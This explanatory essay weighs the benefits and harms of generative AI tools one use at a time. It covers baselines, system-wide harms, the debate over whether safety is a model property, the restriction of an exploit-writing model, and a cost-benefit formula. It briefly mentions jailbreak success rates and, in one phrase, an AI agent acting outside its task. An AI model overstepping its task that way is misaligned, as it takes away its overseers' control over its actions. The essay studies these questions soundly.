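# Judging the benefits and harms of generative AI tools by use case

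## What it means to judge an AI tool by its use

Generative AI tools are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or software code in response to a request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and carry out written tasks on almost any subject. Public debate about these tools often centers on whether AI does more good than harm. One proposal for improving the debate is to judge the tools one use at a time instead.

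Three people might use the same chatbot on the same evening. A woman asks it to draft an invitation to her father's seventieth birthday. A pupil asks it to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A man with a tight chest asks whether he should go to hospital or wait until morning.

A bad invitation wastes a minute of the woman's time, and she will spot a mistake at a glance because she knows the date and the address. For the pupil, a correct answer may be the harmful one, because a pupil who copies "x = 2 or x = 3" into an exercise book has finished the homework without learning any algebra. For the man, almost all that matters is whether the answer is correct, but he is badly placed to judge that because he can't tell a heart attack from heartburn. The time and skill that people need to find errors in a tool's output is its *checking burden*. In these examples, it ranges from almost none for the invitation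 to a medical education for the man's question.

Whether the chatbot is beneficial depends on what it is used for. Averaging across uses still requires judging each one separately, because someone has to decide how much each use counts, such as how many pleasant invitations offset one missed heart attack.

### The model, the deployment and the use case

People who argue about "AI" may mean any of three things. One is the *general-purpose model* that underlies a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. The EU AI Act's definition, which *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reproduces, adds that such a model can be built into many different "downstream systems or applications".

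A *deployment* is a model in use as a product, together with its instructions, interface, safeguards and users. The same model can power an open-ended chatbot that gives a pupil both roots of a quadratic equation and a school's tutoring program with instructions to ask for the factors first. A *use case* is narrower than a deployment. It is a specific purpose for using the tool, with the users, the setting and the people affected all stated. The tutoring program has several use cases, including a pupil practising at home and a teacher writing a test.

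Arguments about AI tools get confused when some people mean the model, others the deployment, and others the use. "It makes things up" is a complaint about the model. "It gives away the answers" is a complaint about the deployment, which a school can address by changing the tool's instructions. "Thirteen-year-olds should struggle with algebra on their own" is an objection to the use, which no engineering can resolve. Judging the model and judging a use also require different evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. A model's high score on a medical exam therefore doesn't establish whether someone with chest pain should rely on the chatbot.

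The maker's own description also can't settle what a tool's use is. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes the European legal definition of "intended purpose": the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions. But people will ask a general assistant about chest pain even if the company selling it never mentions the subject. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says providers should therefore consider both what their customers will do with a product and which uses the providers could reasonably foresee.

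### What a use case has to state

Official definitions of an AI use case tend not to list the details that should be specified. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which requires US federal agencies to list their AI use cases every year, defines one in its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) as a "specific scenario" in which AI advances an agency's mission, improves decisions or benefits the public. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) similarly define use cases as the specific scenarios, applications or problems that a system's designers had in mind, also without listing what to specify.

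In *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023) went through the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and asked what a person must know to tell whether a system falls under it. They identified five things: the domain, the purpose, the capability (the technical function that serves the purpose), the user, and the subject (the person the use affects).

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) fills in the list for an invented product called Proctify, which watches students through a webcam during online exams and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour. The domain is education, the purpose is detecting prohibited behaviour in a test, the capability is facial recognition, the user is the instructor and the subject is the student. The paper also includes another subject, the "other occupant", meaning anyone else in the room,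 whom a description of the purpose alone would have missed.

In the draft law that Golpayegani and colleagues analysed in 2023, "user" meant the organisation in charge of the system, which the final text calls the deployer. A use case needs the ordinary sense of the word, the person using the tool. It also needs to specify who that user is and who the subject is, meaning the person affected by the result. Mun and colleagues described their use cases by domain, purpose and capability but did not specifically discuss user and subject, so a reader has to imagine both.

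The five items come from a law that sorts uses by danger. They cover the right facts, but they are not enough to determine whether anyone ends up better off. That requires a *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the tool. Calling something a harm assumes a baseline, as the US standards agency NIST points out in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Suppose the chatbot tells the man to see a doctor in the morning, and he is having a heart attack. The advice has harmed him if he would otherwise have called an ambulance, but it may have saved his life if he would otherwise have ignored the pain for a month.

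People can disagree about the right baseline even when they agree about the facts. NIST gives the case of a tool that serves one group worse than another. One could compare the badly served group with the well served one, or with how the same people would fare without the tool. NIST avoids this dispute by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system. The harm in those examples is unambiguous, but they leave out the harder case, in which everyone gains and some gain much less than others.

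The other addition is a *time horizon*, since some effects arrive at once and others build up over years. The pupil may do better on Friday's homework and worse in next summer's exam. For the three requests of that evening, a full entry might look like this:

| | Invitation | Algebra | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Private life | Education | Health |
| Purpose | Invite guests to a party | Learn to solve quadratic equations | Decide whether to seek urgent care |
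| Capability | Drafting text | Solving and explaining equations | Answering questions about symptoms |
| User | The host | The pupil | The man in pain |
| Person affected | The guests | The pupil | The man and his family |
| Baseline | She writes it herself | A textbook, a parent or a blank page | An ambulance, a web search or bed |
| Time horizon | Until the party | Until the exam, and later courses | Hours |

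### Benefits, harms and the people who bear them

A *benefit* leaves somebody better off than the baseline, as when a pupil with no tutor gets a patient explanation at ten at night. A *harm* leaves somebody worse off, as when Proctify raises a false alarm and a university accuses an honest student of cheating. Golpayegani and colleagues would call the false alarm a consequence, meaning a direct outcome, and the accusation its impact on a person. They also point out that the AI Act defines "risk" as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, whereas the international standard on risk vocabulary also allows for positive effects. An assessor who works from the legal definition alone will therefore leave out the benefits.

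A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in a use: the user, the buyer, the person it affects, the worker it may replace, the developer or the regulator. A mathematics teacher has a stake in the algebra chatbot even if she never opens it. An *affected party* bears the results of a use they did not choose, such as a flatmate who walks into view of the webcam during someone else's exam.

Two kinds of harm are hard to assign to any single use. *Upstream harm* occurs while a model is being built, before anyone uses it, as when a developer copies an illustrator's drawings without permission. *System-wide harm* comes from many uses together and is too small or remote to show in any one of them. If every large employer in a city screens applicants with the same model, one quirk of that model can lead them all to reject the same person, though each employer sees only an ordinary rejection. NIST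 calls this repeated reliance on one model an "algorithmic monoculture".

The related phrase "systemic risk" is best avoided because it has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society, while the EU AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The birthday invitation shows why these harms are a problem for the proposal. It is about as innocent as a use can be, yet it relies on a model whose history may include such harms. NIST places risks at the level of the model or system, the specific use case, and the wider ecosystem. Judging one use directly addresses only the use-case level.

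### How finely to divide uses

Even when a harm does belong to a use, someone has to decide how broadly to define that use. "Education" is too broad for a single verdict, since it includes everything from timetables to Proctify. "Homework help" is narrower, but it still covers both pupils who want an explanation and pupils who want something to copy. A teacher can say yes or no with much confidence only when the use is as specific as "hints that withhold the answer".

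Researchers who study chatbots often have to sort their uses into categories. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) divides students' requests into explaining concepts, summarising readings, drafting, proofreading and editing, with a category for the rest. A school might welcome the proofreading but forbid the drafting. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) separates questions about symptoms from general health information, fitness coaching and emotional wellbeing, among others. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which studies ways to make chatbot users aware of risks as they type, started with an existing scheme of 24 categories, but the researchers found it too coarse for their purpose. The scheme grouped physical and mental health with beauty and self-care. It also did not separate legal or financial advice from other "how-to" advice, so a question about bankruptcy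 could count as the same use as one about tiling a bathroom.

A domain is an even broader category. Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) brought together practitioners of medicine, journalism and law to list benefits and harms in each field. The medical benefits listed in CASMI's *AI Safety* include spotting eye disease in retinal scans, processing bills and offering therapy through chatbots. "AI in medicine" is a more specific topic than "AI", but it covers such different uses that a single yes or no would still mean very little.

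Medical regulators faced this problem long before chatbots. The US Food and Drug Administration's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) explains how the agency decides whether a narrow use of a device falls within a general use it has already cleared. For example, the agency had cleared ultrasound for evaluating soft tissue. If a maker wanted to add "discrimination of tendons and nerves", the agency saw this as the same use described in more detail. But it saw "help in telling benign from malignant breast lesions" as a new use, because a false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy. The distinction rested on the decision a doctor would base on the image, and hardly at all on the machine or the body part.

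Narrowing the population works the same way. The FDA considered using a blood test for an ulcer-causing bacterium in children to be the same use. But when the maker of a test for a rare clotting deficiency proposed using it to predict strokes in large numbers of adults without symptoms, the FDA considered that a new use. The agency declined to offer a "bright line rule", but its criteria include whether the specific use brings new risks, whether it affects public health much more, whether there is evidence about it, and whether the old measures of success still apply.

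A similar rule would work for chatbots. A use would be split into separate entries only if the split could change the verdict. Giving pupils hints and giving them finished answers need separate entries, but hints for fourteen-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds can probably share one.

Dividing uses too finely can make reporting impractical, however. For its 2025 inventory, OMB called it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every instance of off-the-shelf commercial AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) therefore lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once for all its offices, such as generating first drafts of documents. High-impact uses still need individual entries. The compromise is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that drafting a letter to refuse a benefit has higher stakes than drafting a routine office notice.

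Counts of use cases also become hard to interpret. NASA listed 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The agency's spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting and said actual use had not changed much.

A seller who can choose how to define a use can nearly always find a narrow one in which a product does well, and a critic can find one in which it fails. Very narrow uses also tend to lack direct evidence, since nobody will run an experiment on every combination of topic, age and wording. Anyone who judges a use should therefore be ready to explain why they defined it as they did and whether their conclusion would hold if the definition were broader or narrower.

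### Three claims to test

The case for judging AI by use rests on three separate claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

*Benefits and harms vary with the use.* The invitation and the chest pain show that this is true to some degree. The stronger claim, which needs testing, is that the variation is large enough to change verdicts, so that a tool which helps in one use has no effect or does harm in another. The best evidence would come from randomised trials of similar tools in different uses, each with a clear baseline. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a tool or to a comparison condition. The groups then differ only by luck in other respects, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome that is too large for luck to the tool. Records of tools in everyday service would have to supplement the trials, since people in trials may not behave as they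 do at home. The claim would be doubtful if results were much the same across uses, or if they depended far more on the model or the user's skill than on the purpose.

Many people who write about AI assume that naming the use makes debate more productive. CASMI complains of vague thinking framed in "ethical abstractions", and Neil Selwyn, in his notes for *Critical EdTech* (2026), urges people to be specific about which AI they mean and exactly how others are using it. Both recommend specificity without measuring its effect. To test the claim, researchers would have to give comparable groups either the general question or a named use, then compare whether people understand each other's reasons better, revise their views in light of evidence or reach a workable decision. There is also reason to doubt the claim, because a narrow question can be precise about the wrong thing. Selwyn argues in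 the same notes that if a racist police force uses AI in a racist way, the conversation to have is about policing, and quibbling over the algorithm's accuracy gets in its way.

*Naming the use shows which people disagree and about what.* People often disagree about a use's *acceptability*, meaning whether it should be allowed or developed, which is different from whether it works. Mun and colleagues give the example of educational AI, which can offer an affordable personal tutor but can also leave students over-reliant on it. Two parents may agree on both points, yet one may support the AI tutor because no other tutor is within reach, while the other opposes it because the school already provides one. Evidence for the claim would have to come from surveys that ask the same people about AI in general and about named uses, record their reasons, and include enough affected people to represent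 more than the enthusiasts. If the same people opposed every use for the same reasons, naming the use would add nothing to what the general question had shown.

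## Where harm arises: in the model, in the use, or across society

Judging AI tools by their uses makes sense only if the harms arise from those uses, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether they do. Some hold that a model is neither safe nor dangerous until someone uses it. Others answer that certain abilities are dangerous enough to justify limits on the model itself, whatever its users intend. Some critics of the industry reject both views. They think the worst harms come from building and selling these systems on a vast scale, and that an individual user can't undo those harms by being careful.

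### The case that harm depends on the use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that in most cases nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick the reader into opening something harmful. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show it to the chatbot that drafts the text.

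The argument runs as follows:

1. What makes a text harmful often lies outside the text, like the web page behind a link.
2. A model has only the information that its user supplies, and a criminal will leave out the incriminating part.
3. A developer can therefore keep a model from helping criminals only by making it refuse everyone who asks for the same sort of text.
4. Refusing everyone usually costs too much. A model that could never write a phishing email could not write emails at all.

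Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly accurate model for summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Homework is a milder case. The prompt "solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" doesn't show whether a pupil is copying out an answer or a parent is checking one.

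Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. The exceptions also include long passages of copyrighted text that a model reproduces from its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor first included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented, so such images fall under the rule rather than the exceptions. They accepted the correction, but added that refusing to produce any nudes is still a trade-off worth making.

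That concession turns a claim about what is possible into a claim about the harm and benefit of refusing. Suppose that a share *p* of requests of some kind come from people who would each use the answer to do harm *H* that they could not otherwise have done, and that each honest request brings a benefit *B*. Refusing all of them does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If one request in a thousand is malicious, *H* has to be more than 999 times *B*. The harm from emails is well below that threshold, because criminals can write their own and scanners catch many of them. The harm from nude images may well exceed it. The argument cannot establish in advance which other kinds of request would meet the threshold.

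Where harm arises can also change as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to measure the *marginal risk* of misuse, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do. They argued in 2024 that a would-be bioterrorist can already find out online how to create a pathogen, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the cells and spreading the pathogen. They also reported that models anyone can download added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws. Both claims depend on what models could add at the time, so a more capable model could make them false without invalidating the argument's logic.

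Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse. They treat reliance on flawed medical or legal advice as a separate problem, for which they say studying models makes sense. The man with chest pain, for instance, is not misusing the chatbot, and if it gives him bad advice, the fault may lie in the model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that defends civil liberties online, takes a similar approach to policy. In EFF's *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits*, Tori Noble, Katharine Trendacosta and Kit Walsh (2026) urge regulators to look at the effects of a specific use, by a specific organisation, in a specific context. They draw on EFF's experience with encryption, where regulators who think only of criminals hiding their messages can badly harm dissidents who need to hide theirs.

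Their most telling comparison is between two uses of AI to read documents in bulk. A government can sift through its citizens' private data, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group has used language models to go through millions of pages of police misconduct records. EFF objects to the state using this ability to monitor the public but approves of the public using it to scrutinize the state. Noble and her colleagues see very little risk of undeserved consequences for the officers. That judgment seems hasty, since a model that misreads a file could put an innocent officer under suspicion. But the state and the public do differ in power, and testing the model would not reveal that difference.

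EFF's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), makes a weaker comparison between a general-purpose model that compiles information on citizens and a specialised model that makes a website easier for people with poor sight to use. Both the model and the use differ, so the comparison cannot show which one explains the difference in harm.

The best reply to this position is that developers can obtain some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same observation, that a request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. It proposes verifying who users are and giving the riskier answers only to verified users. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that a company can review hundreds of requests from one account far more easily than it can judge each request alone. Both measures act on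 how the model is deployed, an option left out when the choice is only between "the model" and "the use".

### The case for acting on the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejected their slogan. He thinks some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. In his view, finding the right place takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

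Narayanan and Kapoor ask where somebody can tell that a request is harmful, while O'Keefe asks where somebody can best prevent the harm. These may be different places. Whether attack code does damage depends on who runs it, but by the time a hospital discovers an attack, its records may be gone, and the developer may have been the only party able to stop the attack in time. Acting on the model makes most sense when one ability serves many harmful purposes equally well and the defences outside the model are not ready.

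Safety engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream safety" for their profession's traditional approach, which assesses a product in the place where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies, because it may touch frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. "Upstream safety" is their term for what AI developers do when they test a model's general abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, without reference to any particular application. (The term is unrelated to upstream harm.)

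Much of McDermid and colleagues' experience supports judging a tool by its use. One of them advised on an electric car motor that engineers tried to assess independently of any particular car. This was harder than assessing an actual design, because the motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the engineers had to analyse every arrangement. A chatbot has far more possible uses than a motor. McDermid and colleagues also point out that safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules have succeeded tens of percent of the time in tests. But they say that whether this gap is unacceptable depends on the context of use.

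McDermid and colleagues also warn of *common cause failure*, in which one underlying problem makes several systems fail at nearly the same time. Assessments of single uses will miss this danger. Two apparently different models that learned from the same data will probably share limitations, so if a company uses one to check the other, both may miss the same error. Sector regulators have a similar blind spot. A maritime agency has neither the legal power nor the staff to look beyond ships, and no such agency would consider what happens if the booking systems for every form of transport fail together. McDermid and colleagues therefore propose that existing regulators judge the uses in their own sectors while a national AI regulator watches for risks that span sectors. The EU has moved partly in this direction by regulating general-purpose models as well as uses.

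### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

One way to act on a model is to limit who can use it. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

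The reasoning closely fits O'Keefe's position. An engineer protecting a hospital and a gang trying to hold its records for ransom both start by looking for a weakness in its software. They need the same ability, which works as well on a bank or a power grid. Rules for AI in hospitals or banks would not remove that ability.

Outside evaluations support part of Anthropic's account. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

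Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The case for restricting the model therefore rests mainly on its ability to write exploits. Attackers need that ability, but defenders also benefit from it because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

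Anthropic's restriction always distinguished between uses, because it admitted organisations for a stated purpose. Within six months, the company went from withholding a model to controlling how different people could use one. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor model, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which passed sensitive cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners with fewer safeguards. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

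The US government took a blunter approach. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both new models. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that Anthropic responded by shutting off all access to them. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. In the meantime, nobody could use Fable 5, even for tasks unrelated to hacking.

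EFF, in an article on the controls, objected that other companies' models were already catching up, so the order took the best tools away from people repairing software without making anyone safer. Anthropic had itself predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread. Restricting one model can therefore gain time for repairs, but is unlikely to keep an ability from attackers permanently. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours giving defenders access first, and warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could centralise control and leave society less resilient. The best argument against acting on models is that whoever decides who may use a powerful one gains a power that can itself do harm.

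### The objection to "responsible use"

In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney criticise people who acknowledge the harms of AI systems but still want to leave room for responsible use. They call this middle ground untenable and describe six things that tend to happen when someone defends it.

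Users take criticism of a system as an accusation against themselves. They point to people with real unmet needs, such as those who lack health advice, as though the need proved that the tool meets it. When critics bring up data centres, they ask whether the critics eat meat or travel by plane. They warn that blunt statements will put other people off. They credit "AI" with scientific advances in fields other than their own, often based on news stories that obscure which technology the scientists used. They say the tools may be dangerous for people in general, but that they know how to check the output. Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know they are safe.

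The argument beneath these observations has three steps:

1. The central problems lie in the systems at large, in the companies behind them and in those companies' growing influence over governments.
2. One user's care and good intentions do not change any of that.
3. People who publicly defend responsible use do the companies' work for them.

If all this is right, someone who accepts that the harms are serious should ask whether the need justifies using a chatbot at all, rather than how to use one well. That question applies even to the birthday invitation.

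Bender and Muldowney also want people to stop talking about "AI" as one thing, but they would divide it by technology. Their example is optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into searchable text. Journalists relied on it long before chatbots existed. A researcher who needs it has no reason to defend chatbots, even though a chatbot can do roughly the same job. Bender and Muldowney suggest that anyone still tempted by a chatbot ask which need the use meets, how else that need might be met, what evidence there is that the tool works, and whether the result is valuable enough to outweigh the ethical problems. The second question is about the baseline. They ask for much of what a careful use-case assessment would contain, but they also count the harms of the whole system against the use.

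Dividing by technology groups a language model that searches police misconduct records with one that helps a government spy on its citizens. But if we divide only by use, "reading scanned documents" is a single entry whether a small dedicated program or a giant general-purpose model does the work, although the two may have very different downsides. The description of a use case should therefore also include the technology that supplies the capability.

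Some of the six observations are about how people argue, and a defensive person may still be right. The question of how users can know they are safe is more substantial, and the answer depends on the use. The woman with the invitation can check the output, but the man with chest pain cannot. Some argue that defending certain uses helps the companies, while others see more danger in staying away. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published before Bender and Muldowney's essay, argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. Neither side has measured the effect it describes.

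The best reply to Bender and Muldowney is that judging generative AI as a whole gives little guidance about what to change. If a country decided that its data centres use too much electricity, it would still have to choose whether to cut, say, generated videos or medical research, and for that it would need to know what each use is worth.

### Why some harms escape a count of uses

That reply works only if the harms counted for each use include its share of the wider damage, and at present they usually do not. EFF's article mentions that environmental and labour-market effects may weigh against a use, but leaves both outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises an expert report that puts job disruption, market concentration, environmental damage and intellectual property disputes in a separate category from misuse and malfunction. Use-by-use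 counts omit these harms for different reasons.

Making one invitation with a generative AI tool uses too little electricity for anyone to notice, but a utility company that expects billions of requests may build a power station. Counting only the electricity used for each request also leaves out what the developer used to train the model before anyone could use it.

The harm from copying training data occurs before anyone uses the model. The woman cannot undo the copying of an illustrator's drawings by writing the invitation herself, though her subscription may help pay for the next model and the next round of copying. Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for copyrighted text is different because the protected passage appears in an answer, so an assessor can find it in a particular use.

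Job loss from generative AI depends on how many people use it instead of hiring someone. If one café owner has a chatbot translate a menu, a translator loses an hour's work, but if thousands do, the translator loses a living, and so do the other translators who might have offered advice or shared work. The harm to each person grows with the number of others affected, so adding up the lost hours would understate the total harm.

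Concentrated power comes from many people depending on the same few suppliers. On the night of 12 June, every task that relied on Fable 5 stopped at once because of a dispute between one company and one government. An assessor who had examined any of those tasks separately could have found nothing wrong with it. A writer for the legal site Lawfare argued that hundreds of millions of users have come to depend on commercial AI, and that showing that access can vanish overnight teaches other countries to look for suppliers elsewhere. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further, arguing that certain advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right and are no longer only instruments. The June shutdown is troubling even without that stronger claim, since ordinary dependence was enough to cause the disruption.

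### Better stories that resemble one another

The clearest example of a harm that arises only across many uses comes from an experiment on story-writing. In a 2024 study in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser compared people who wrote short stories using plot ideas from generative AI with people who wrote without them. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and more enjoyable, but those stories were also significantly more similar to each other. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes this result as a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the stories as a whole become less novel.

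Each of those stories would pass a use-by-use assessment, because it pleases both the writer and the reader. The loss is visible only when someone compares the stories.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as essays by GPT-4. It also reports that Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas clustered together when people brainstormed with ChatGPT. The effect also appears with non-generative AI. According to *AI and jobs*, Riedl and Bogert found that 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games improved but converged on similar opening moves.

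Later experiments suggest that the loss of variety is avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers had a model produce 300 plots while adopting ten different personas, checked that the plots were varied, and then had people write stories with or without them. They concluded that the sameness may come from giving everyone the same version of a tool, and that designers can build in variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people and AI systems produced stories over many rounds. AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but became less varied. Mixed networks began with about as much variety as all-human ones and ended with the most.

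These findings weaken any claim that AI assistance must make writing uniform. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and people. Counting harms one use at a time would still miss a loss of variety, because a researcher has to compare many people's stories to detect it. But the findings do show that changing how a tool is deployed can remedy a harm that appears only across a whole society.

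### Charging each use its share

Some harms belong to a use outright, and others can be divided among uses with varying success:

| Harm | Can a use carry it? | What to charge |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing loss, or a missed heart attack | Yes | The whole harm |
| Electricity for answering requests | Yes, in tiny amounts | The electricity each request takes |
| Electricity for training | Only by an agreed rule | A share based on computation |
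| Jobs | Yes, if one employer replaces staff; otherwise only for a whole group of users | The losses that would not occur without that group |
| Lost variety | Only for a group of uses | The fall in variety that the group causes |
| Copying without permission | No | Nothing; the developer owes the debt |
| Concentrated power | Hardly at all | Nothing; the remedy lies with the market or the state |

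An assessor can identify the use in which a person was harmed even when the problem may have started in the model, as with a bad answer about chest pain or an AI agent that acts outside its task. Identifying the use therefore does not always settle who is at fault.

The electricity used to train a model can be divided among the requests it answers. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that training takes 50 gigawatt-hours and the model answers 100 billion requests before its maker retires it. Training then adds half a watt-hour to each request of average length, on top of the electricity needed to answer it. This average can mislead. If people send 200 billion requests instead, the training share per request halves, so each request looks cleaner even though the data centres use more electricity in total.

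Another method is to ask what would change if a use stopped. Not using AI for one invitation would change nothing, because no company alters its plans over a single request. If everyone stopped using chatbots for homework, a company might build a smaller data centre or delay a training run. The method therefore works better for whole use cases than for individual requests, and it can be applied to jobs as well as electricity. A similar method exists for variety. Moon, Green and Kushlev's comparison measures how much each essay adds to a collection, and a publisher could use it to see how a writing tool affects a year's submissions.

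Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should bear some of the social costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but they add that there is no legal way to enforce this. A levy could similarly make developers pay for the social costs of the electricity their tools use. Companies would probably pass the levy on in their prices, and people would then give up the uses they value least.

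Dividing harm among a model's uses does not work for copying without permission. If the wrong done to an illustrator is divided among 100 billion requests, each share is too small to affect any decision, but the illustrator is no better off. Asking the illustrator for permission or paying them would help, and only the developer can do either.

The harm from concentrated power is also hard to assign to individual uses. Even if every household had stopped using chatbots to write invitations in May, Anthropic and the US government could still have cut off everyone else in June. A regulator could reduce that power by requiring hospitals, banks and transport companies to have a second supplier ready. McDermid and colleagues' warning about common causes of failure implies that the second supplier's model should be trained on different data, since otherwise both models may fail at the same time.

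## How to weigh the benefits and harms of one use

Once an assessor knows which harms belong to a use, somebody still has to set them against the benefits. People do this informally all the time. A café owner who lets a chatbot translate the menu has decided that the time saved is worth an occasional silly mistake. Writing the reasoning down takes longer, but it lets other people see exactly which step they disagree with. The steps can go in this order:

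1. State the use case and its baseline.
2. List the stakeholders, including those who will never open the tool.
3. Estimate what a correct output gains over the baseline, and how often the output will be wrong.
4. Estimate how many of the errors somebody will catch, and what it costs to look for them.
5. Put a price on the errors that slip through.
6. Write down who gains and who pays.
7. Add a share of any system-wide harm.
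8. Set a date for review.

CASMI's workshop offers a workable method for the second step. Each doctor, journalist or lawyer first worked alone, listing as many benefits and harms as possible. The groups then combined similar ideas and ranked them by impact. In a separate exercise, they wrote short scenarios about the future of their field, with a setting, events and characters, which meant they had to decide who would be harmed.

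### The formula

Steps three to five fit into one line of arithmetic:

V = pB − (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L] − C

V is the average value of using the tool once, compared with the baseline. The other letters stand for the following:

- *p* is the chance that the output is right.
- *B* is the gain over the baseline when it is right.
- *d* is the chance that somebody catches an error.
- *R* is the cost of redoing the work after somebody catches one.
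- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *C* is the *checking cost*, which is the checking burden expressed as a number. Somebody pays it every time, whether or not there is an error to find.

The expression in square brackets is the average harm from an error. A share *d* of errors leads only to rework, and the rest cause the full loss. Every quantity has to be in the same unit. Minutes are convenient because much of the benefit of these tools is saved time, but then someone has to decide how many minutes a patient's pain is equivalent to, and that will always be the most disputable number in the calculation.

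### A menu and a set of discharge instructions

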